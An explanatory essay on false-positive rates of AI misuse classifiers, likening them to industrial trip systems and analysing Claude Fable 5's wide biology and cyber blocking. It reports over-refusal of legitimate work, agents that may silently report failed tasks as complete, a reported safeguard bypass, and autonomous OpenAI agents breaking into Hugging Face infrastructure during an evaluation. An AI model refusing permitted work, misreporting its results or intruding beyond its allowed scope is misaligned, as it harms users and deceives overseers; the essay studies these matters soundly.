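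The later version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so given sampling error alone, the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. The classifiers covered only chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, which works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes those numbers anyway. It screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, built from a smaller language model. The system then combines the two scores and refuses if the result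 is too high.

In one month of traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05 percent, or about one in 110 of those escalated. The first stage can be oversensitive because its false alarms use computing time but don't cause refusals. It needs to be oversensitive because an attack it misses never reaches the second stage. The probe and the classifier also agree less than two ordinary classifiers do. Plant designers seek the same benefit when they mix makes of transmitter to reduce common-cause failures.

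Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on harmless queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 87 percent lower than for the first generation. In their paper on the result, Cunningham and colleagues instead counted flags as a share of all queries in a shadow deployment, where a system judges real traffic without acting on it. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the rate for harmless ones should be a little under 0.05 percent.

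The 87 percent drop is less reliable because it compares 0.38 percent of conversations with 0.05 percent of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. The classifiers also covered different weapons and guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation design refused 0.073 percent of production traffic. By that comparison, the new system reduced refusals by about a third.

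### What 0.05 percent adds up to

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. If 100 requests are harmful and the safeguard catches 95 of them, it makes about 5,095 blocks, of which only 1.9 percent are correct. The share depends heavily on how common harmful requests are:

| Harmful requests a day | Caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
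|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 66% |

In the first row, at least half the blocks would be correct only if the safeguard wrongly blocked no more than about one harmless request in 105,000. The safeguard can still be worth using when most of its blocks are wrong, since stopping 95 harmful requests may matter more than avoiding 5,000 interruptions. But a reviewer who sees fifty false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss every alarm, as people in the alarm experiments did.

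For a person, the same rate is easy to live with. Someone who sends 5,000 requests a year, or about 20 each working day, would have two or three wrongly blocked if the errors were spread evenly. An agent is more exposed. If it makes 200 exchanges in one run and the safeguard screens each independently, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent

If a safeguard wrongly stops about 0.05 percent of exchanges, a run of 1,000 exchanges has a 39 percent chance of being stopped by mistake. To wrongly stop no more than 1 percent of 200-exchange runs, the safeguard would need a false positive rate of about 0.005 percent per exchange, a tenth of the present rate.

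The exchanges in a run are not independent, because they usually concern the same subject. If false positives came in groups of five within a run, only about 2 percent of runs would be affected instead of 9.5 percent. But those runs would be hard to complete, because a retry would probably be blocked too. A person whose request is blocked can rephrase it or do the step by hand, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete.

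### Refusals in biology and computer security

Biologists and security specialists work with dangerous subjects every day, so they get far more refusals than the average user. Wintermute and colleagues built their benchmark from 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks that hide a hazard. One routine task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a step towards antivenom. In one red-team task, the user asks for help producing a protein without naming it, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin.

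Each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent received every task three times. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen" in both.

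The comparison is a hard test for the filters because the benchmark's designers kept obvious warning words out of the red-team tasks, while the routine tasks are full of them. Wintermute and colleagues also accept that a cautious developer might choose to refuse some of the routine tasks. The results show that these safeguards handle disguised hazards badly, but not how they would handle openly harmful requests.

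LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six openly available classifiers on their own on 73 of these tasks. The most sensitive, Llama Guard 4, caught 76 percent of the threats but refused 55 percent of the legitimate work. Another, Shieldstral, gives each request a danger score and lets the user choose the threshold. It gave the legitimate tasks a higher average score than the threats, so no threshold could make it useful here. LatchBio concedes that the tasks differ from the data some of these classifiers were trained on.

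Refusal rates vary with the type of task as well as the subject. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), three Claude models each refused in more than half of their attempts to design DNA fragments for assembly, while almost no model refused to program a laboratory robot. Three of the models tested refused every attempt at a disguised task that involved evading DNA order screening, where refusing was correct.

Campbell and colleagues used requests from real work instead of invented ones. At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers took 2,390 prompts from the competition, all legitimate, and tested three models on them. The models refused 12.2 percent overall:

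| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Log analysis | None |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Stating that the user has authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not stating it | 11.6% |

Prompts that said "I'm on the blue team", the defenders' side, were refused more often. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when the task was sensitive, which would explain some of the gap. But when the researchers removed such statements from the prompts, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, so the statements probably caused some of the refusals. A model can't verify them, and attackers make the same claims.

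These rates are a poor guide to current systems because the three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) date from 2024. The study also identified refusals by matching phrases, and it counted vague answers as refusals. The differences between tasks are more informative than the 12.2 percent average.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that 5,000 of a service's 10 million daily requests come from scientists who study toxins. A safeguard that blocked all 5,000 and nothing else would have a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, the same as one that spread its mistakes evenly over all users. The service would be useless to the toxin scientists, yet its published rate would look excellent. Measured rates show the same pattern in a milder form:

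| Measurement | Average | Hard-hit group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first-generation classifiers | 0.38 points added on ordinary conversations | 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions |
| GPT-4 on XSTest | 6.4% fully refused | 52% of questions about fictional characters' private details |
| Three models on cyber defence | 12.2% | 43.8% of system hardening |
| Four Claude models on harmless protein design | 43.8% | 84% of enzyme design |

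The same first-generation classifiers wrongly flagged only 1.5 percent of easier chemistry exam questions, so even "chemistry" can be too broad a group. In the protein tests of Weidener and colleagues, the four Claude models refused only 10 percent of the harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure. They refused every harmless prompt about making a protein more stable, but there were only three.

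An average can hide missed threats too. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 88 percent of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and German, but only 44 percent in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. Harmful prompts in the latter languages produced weaker internal signs of harm, so fewer of them led to a refusal. The researchers adjusted the threshold for detecting harm in each language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and used the result to steer the model towards or away from refusing. In the languages with little text online, this widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

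To find such groups, a company has to sort its traffic by subject, task and language before it calculates rates, and it needs enough requests in each group. If the true false positive rate is 0.05 percent, a sample of 1,000 requests has about a 61 percent chance of containing no false positives. For a small profession, a benchmark of typical tasks may be the only practical measure.

### Whether safer models must refuse more

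Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between their refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. They concluded that most models achieve safety by over-refusing. The correlation describes the models of the time well, but it doesn't show that the two rates have to rise together. Moving the refusal threshold, like moving a trip point, reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a better classifier can reduce both.

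Anthropic's classifiers did so early on. The version that refused 44 percent of traffic and the one that refused 1.74 percent covered the same kinds of weapon, and the later version let through fewer of the attacks in a replayed sample. (Attackers had not had a chance to adapt to it.) Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, using paid attackers who tried to extract answers to eight dangerous questions. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five:

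| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, both classifiers | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, starting with the probe | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

All three later designs have lower vulnerability and refusal rates than the first. But the vulnerability rates are based on only 13 vulnerabilities for the first design and 8 for the other three combined. If all the designs were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed during testing. The probe design refuses more than the two designs above it, so its main advantage over them is that it takes little compute.

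Comparisons between companies point the same way. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse and ran each five times. The next table sets those results beside refusals of harmless biology prompts:

| Model | Clearly harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 33% |
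| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 77% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Grok and Gemini refused nearly all the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones, which suggests that safety doesn't require over-refusal. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.5, which already refused every harmful one. But the harmful prompts were direct requests, without the tricks that attackers use to get past safeguards. Opus 4.7's additional refusals might help it resist such tricks, which this benchmark doesn't measure.

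A middle group of prompts concerns dangerous organisms and toxins. Grok refused 82 percent of these and Gemini refused 17 percent. Weidener and colleagues count these refusals as correct when they rank the models, and Grok comes first. Counting them as correct is debatable, because the prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment.

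Changing the training data can also reduce over-refusal with little loss of safety. The sample refusals used to train models usually open with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small models on the same samples with the stock phrase removed. Llama 3.1 8B then properly answered 71 percent of XSTest's harmless questions instead of 39 percent. Its rate of complying with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one test and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. Its average score against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, barely changed. Without the stock phrase, the models apparently learned from the reasons to consider what the user was asking for rather than react to alarming words.

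## Setting the balance between misuse and over-refusal in deployed AI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that sent almost every question about biology to an older model. The company expected many of those questions to be harmless, but accepted this because making the safeguards more precise first would have delayed the release. It narrowed the safeguards over the following months, though at one point it had to widen them.

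### A trip point inside the normal range

In April, Anthropic had given a model of the same class only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the first version for the general public. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5's safeguard classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fires, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

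Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company no longer considered this enough, because its new models could do real scientific work and well-funded groups might want help with dangerous research. Harmful and harmless biology also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

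Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band the "safety margin" and describes Fable 5's as much larger than that of any earlier launch. The pipeline also has a margin, since it trips at 45 bar to protect pipe rated for 48. But the pipeline's normal pressure seldom reaches 45 bar, whereas Fable 5's trip point in biology was inside the normal operating range, where ordinary questions that people ask all day could trigger it.

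The day after the launch, Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported complaints that the model was refusing harmless questions. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz, quoted in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, complained that the word "cancer" set off the biology safeguard. In a journalist's test reported in *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a question about how cancer misinformation spreads online also set it off.

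Anthropic had set the classifier to catch most of biology, so it was working as configured when it blocked cancer questions. A block on "hello" is harder to explain, but it may happen because the classifiers also check material the user did not type. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists saved memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. A biologist whose saved notes mention a virus might therefore set off the safeguard with a greeting.

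### How often the safeguards fired

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 reports blocks in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure is an early observation, not a limit, and it includes correct blocks as well as false positives. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.05 percent of queries for its Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that rate does not apply to Fable 5, whose classifiers cover far more subjects.

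Other published figures measure different things. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate for a separate restriction on requests about developing advanced language models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives results from two testing firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. AI Catalog, a news aggregator, repeats a figure from the technology site The Decoder.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
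| About 0.03% | Traffic affected by the restriction on language-model development alone |
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| About 8% | Tasks in Artificial Analysis's set of ten tests |
| About 9% | All requests, according to The Decoder |
| Nearly 100% | Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions |

A safeguard's trigger rate can look far worse when measured per session than per request. Suppose each request has the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, and 5 percent of sessions include a fallback. The chance per request is then about 0.05 percent if each session has 100 requests, or about 0.26 percent if each has 20.

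The Decoder's 9 percent is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure. Both figures could describe ordinary use only if the affected sessions were nearly twice as long as average and the safeguards blocked every request in them. The 9 percent more likely comes from a set of test questions, as the 8 percent does.

None of the figures shows how many blocks were wrong, and that number depends on how a wrong block is defined. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its own systems, counts as high-risk dual use, and Fable 5 blocks it by design. A tester working under contract would consider that block a false positive, but Anthropic considers it correct. A provider can therefore lower its false positive rate by widening the range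 of requests it intends to block.

### Wide blocking as the price of an early release

Anthropic argues that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The wide block let programmers and analysts use the model in the meantime, while biologists got answers from Opus 4.8, as they would have during a delay. Some people were therefore better off than if Anthropic had waited, and hardly anyone was worse off.

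The retrained biology classifier arrived about two months after the launch. The model was offline for nearly three weeks of that time, so other users gained about 40 days of access, assuming the retraining would have taken as long without a release. It might have taken longer, because Anthropic uses data from live traffic to find false positives.

The argument holds only while the block is temporary. Once a more precise classifier is possible, the benefit of an early release no longer offsets the harm of each further week of wide blocking. A company already earning money from programmers also has less reason to hurry than one that can't release its model until it fixes the biology classifier. Anthropic had another alternative besides delay, which was to launch with a narrower block and accept more risk of misuse. Whether it was right to reject that option depends on how bad the worst misuse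 would be.

### One reported bypass, many more false positives

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

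Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers, and the technique let through only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

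A miss that Anthropic judged harmless stopped the whole service for almost three weeks and left programmers with more false positives. No authority intervened over the model's refusal to discuss cancer. A plant's owner pays for both false trips and accidents, although workers and neighbours may suffer more from the accidents. An AI company faces official pressure mainly over misses, while its users suffer most of the harm from false positives. A written maximum for false positives would give the company a reason to consider them the next time it has to respond quickly to a miss.

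### What the later reductions measured

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. Staff rewrote its constitution, the list of permitted and forbidden subjects, to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. They then checked that the retrained classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms and lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

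An 85 percent reduction can still leave a high false-positive rate. If the first classifier flagged nearly every elementary biology question, the new one would still flag about 15 percent of them. Anthropic reports the reduction but not the remaining rate, and it gives no figure showing whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a looser threshold.

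The next reduction came in September, with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells programmers to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The equivalent on a pipeline would be deciding that a pressure of 45 bar is acceptable after all, which may well be right but would reduce trips without making the pressure transmitters more accurate.

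In November, Anthropic chose to delay instead. The company said it had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive also published an essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

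Amodei did not specify whether the classifiers missed too much or blocked too much. Either problem could rule out another wide block. Widening the block does little to stop a request disguised well enough to look ordinary. As models become dangerous in more subjects, a company that blocks each subject almost entirely has less and less to release.

### A less capable model as the safe state

Fallback made Fable 5's wide margin tolerable. On Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, much as a tripped valve stays closed until an operator resets it. Flagged text left in the conversation may trip Fable 5 again, so the user often has to edit the earlier message before switching back.

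Users can turn automatic switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable 5 have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, the program receives only a signal that the model has stopped. The same classifier can therefore leave a person in a chat with a slightly worse answer but halt an unattended agent completely.

How much worse the answer is depends on the task. On a test of business workflows that gave zero for every safeguard intervention, Fable 5 scored 17.1 percent, while Opus 5, a newer model with lighter safeguards, scored 26.9 percent. The interventions may explain only part of that gap, but they show why Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included fallback answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure.

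A fallback is safe only if the second model cannot give much dangerous help, which Anthropic has to recheck as its models improve. By August, biology requests fell back to Opus 5, which the company considered less capable than Fable 5 of helping someone make a weapon. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, was better at biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 needed biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and also falls back to Opus 5.

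At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 also used fallbacks hidden from users to limit its help with developing advanced language models. After complaints, the company apologised and made these fallbacks visible. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

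Making fallbacks visible to users is worthwhile despite that drawback. A user who doesn't know about a fallback may trust a poor answer or spend hours looking for the mistake in their own work. The user also can't report the false positive, so the company is less likely to find it.

### Verified access as an authorised bypass

A plant lets a technician bypass a safety function after a supervisor approves it, and good practice limits the bypass to that one function. AI companies do something similar with verified-access programmes, which lift certain safeguards for people whose identity and work the company has checked. Anthropic gave cyber defenders Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. For biologists, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but leave the cyber ones in place.

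The June launch post promised that some biomedical researchers would be able to join an access programme in the coming weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* said that life-science research tasks were still blocked in the company's most capable model and that the access programme had not yet launched. By September, about three months after the June launch, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government. The programme offered Mythos 5.1, which only a set of US organisations could use at that point.

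Access has since widened. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use that model, and security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several others, including Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that the public model still sends many cyber and biology queries to less capable models, so specialists without verified access get weaker answers.

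A bypass on a pipeline switches off protection for a few hours, until the technician repairs the transmitter. Verified access is based on a person's job, so it has no such end point, and anyone who takes over the account inherits it. The company therefore needs to renew its checks and keep records of use. At launch, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

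The speed of approval also matters. A shift supervisor can approve a bypass during the shift, but an organisation that applies to a verification programme during an emergency may get its answer too late.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which the independent evaluator METR investigated in August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's attempt to use AI to investigate the break-in.

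The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face needed to reconstruct their order, find out what the attackers had reached and separate real damage from decoys. Its staff first sent the log to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of genuine attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

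The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They ran it on the company's own computers, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face does not name the providers, so the case is not evidence about Fable 5 in particular. But Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that its classifiers are not supposed to block, and by that standard the blocks were false positives. Hugging Face gives no figure for the time it lost, and the investigation succeeded, so the harm may have been small. A company without the skill or hardware to run a large model could have lost much more.

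Changing models worked like a bypass, except that it removed all of the providers' protection at once. The providers could no longer monitor the work, and a malicious user could have made the same switch. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves, and plants would similarly do well to arrange bypasses before an emergency. The company says its experience is not an argument against safeguards, and it shared its feedback with the providers.

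### Where the comparison with industrial trips breaks down

People who want to misuse a model search for ways past its safeguards, whereas rising pressure does not adapt to exploit a transmitter's weaknesses. If a safeguard stops 95 percent of attempts and an attacker tries 20 independent variations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The 5 percent miss rate therefore can't be used as a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can close an account after repeated flags, but a successful technique may work for everyone who learns it, like a common-cause failure across every copy of the model.

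The effort a successful attack takes is a better measure of protection against attackers. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on its safeguards without finding a technique that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a short test. Results like these go out of date as attackers learn, and each new technique may force the provider to accept more false positives, as in June. An AI provider therefore needs a procedure for temporarily exceeding its limit on false positives, whereas a plant can keep the same maximum spurious trip rate for decades.

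To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has answered. A biologist may therefore have to pay for a harmless question that the classifier blocked by mistake.

An unneeded trip still leaves most industrial processes in a safe state, though there are exceptions, such as an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. A refusal may likewise be unsafe for the person who asked. Hugging Face's investigators needed help during an attack, and the company's logs looked suspicious because the attack was real. False positives of this kind happen when they do the most harm, so the average harm per block understates their effect.

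Plant operators also know when a function has tripped, and the process can't go elsewhere, whereas users of an AI service can. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 ordinary requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of them. It also receives 10,000 requests from specialists and wrongly blocks 30 percent of those. That makes 3,500 false positives, or 0.35 percent of all requests. If four in five of the specialists give up and leave, the false positives drop to 1,100 and the rate to 0.11 percent. The rate falls because most of the specialists are no longer in the data, even though the safeguard has not changed. Bypassing a function lowers a plant's trip count in the same way, but operators can look up the bypass in a log.

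The strongest argument for accepting many false positives is the scale of the worst misuse. By the threshold rule for trip points and medical screening, a provider should block a request when

*p* × harm from answering a harmful request > (1 − *p*) × cost of blocking a harmless one

where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and that answering one harmful request raises its chance by one in a million. The expected harm is $10,000. If a refusal costs a harmless user $10, the provider should block any request with more than about one chance in 1,000 of being harmful. Of the requests right at that boundary, 999 in 1,000 would be harmless.

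The threshold should be even lower if the provider sends flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. If that model's answer cuts the user's loss to $1 and is no more useful to an attacker than a refusal, the provider should divert any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. This is probably the best justification for Fable 5's launch settings.

The argument's weakness is that nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure. If it were a hundred times smaller, the expected harm would be $100, and a $10 refusal would be worthwhile only above a 9 percent chance of harm. Blocking may also cost far more than $10 if the request is part of developing a medicine. Anthropic itself points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The argument is persuasive for requests close to making a biological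 weapon but much weaker for debugging, where a single answer can do less harm and other models can give the same help.

### Writing a maximum for an AI safeguard

Anthropic set numerical limits on false positives while developing its first Constitutional Classifiers, which shows that a laboratory can quantify how many are acceptable. The figures it has published for Fable 5 are observed rates and percentage reductions, not limits. The company's public proposals concentrate on misuse that safeguards fail to catch. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that grades techniques for evading safeguards by severity, and none of Amodei's five principles for AI legislation sets a limit on over-refusal.

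The sample requirement below follows the pattern of the pipeline's specification and adds a response for when the rate is too high. Its figures are invented.

| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Keep the main model from giving dangerous help in biology or cybersecurity |
| Safe state | A labelled answer from a less capable model, or a visible refusal if no suitable model exists |
| False positive | A fallback or refusal on a request that two reviewers judge harmless |
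| Ceiling for all users | 0.1% of harmless requests, and 1% of harmless agent runs |
| Ceiling for each listed group | 2% of harmless requests |
| Listed groups | Health questions, biology teaching, software development, incident response |
| Protection against misuse | A separate requirement, which no change made to meet the ceilings may weaken |
| Review trigger | 30 false positives in a monthly sample of 1,000 harmless requests from one group, or any change to a classifier |
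| Temporary exception | Up to 60 days after a launch or a newly found attack, with a published reason and end date |
| Urgent access | A decision within one hour for organisations verified in advance |
| Users who leave | A quarterly survey of people who stopped using the service after a block |

Estimating the overall false-positive rate takes little work, because reviewers need to examine only blocked requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a month and blocks 20,000. Reviewers classify a random sample of 500 blocked requests and find 300 harmless, or 60 percent. That implies about 12,000 false positives, or 0.12 percent of all requests. With sampling error, the true rate is between about 0.11 and 0.13 percent, so the service exceeds its ceiling. Mixing in some unblocked requests would keep reviewers from assuming that every request they see is suspicious.

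The group ceilings need a different sample, drawn from all of a group's harmless requests. If the true rate is 2 percent, the provider should expect 20 false positives in 1,000 requests, and the chance of reaching the trigger of 30 is about 2 percent. If the true rate is 4 percent, that chance is about 95 percent. For a profession too small to supply 1,000 requests a month, the provider could run a benchmark of typical tasks after every change to a classifier.

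Reviewing requests conflicts with privacy. Anthropic introduced its data retention rule for Fable 5 partly to help it find false positives, but business customers objected. The company is introducing a system in which these customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. For those customers, the requirement would have to make them report false positives, and the provider would have to rely on reviewers it did not choose.

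Under the sample, Fable 5 could have launched in June only with a temporary exception for health questions and biology teaching. The retrained classifier was ready just within the 60 days. But an 85 percent cut from nearly total blocking implies that it still blocked about 15 percent of those questions, far above the 2 percent ceiling. If so, Anthropic would have had to improve the classifier again or publish a new exception with its reasons.
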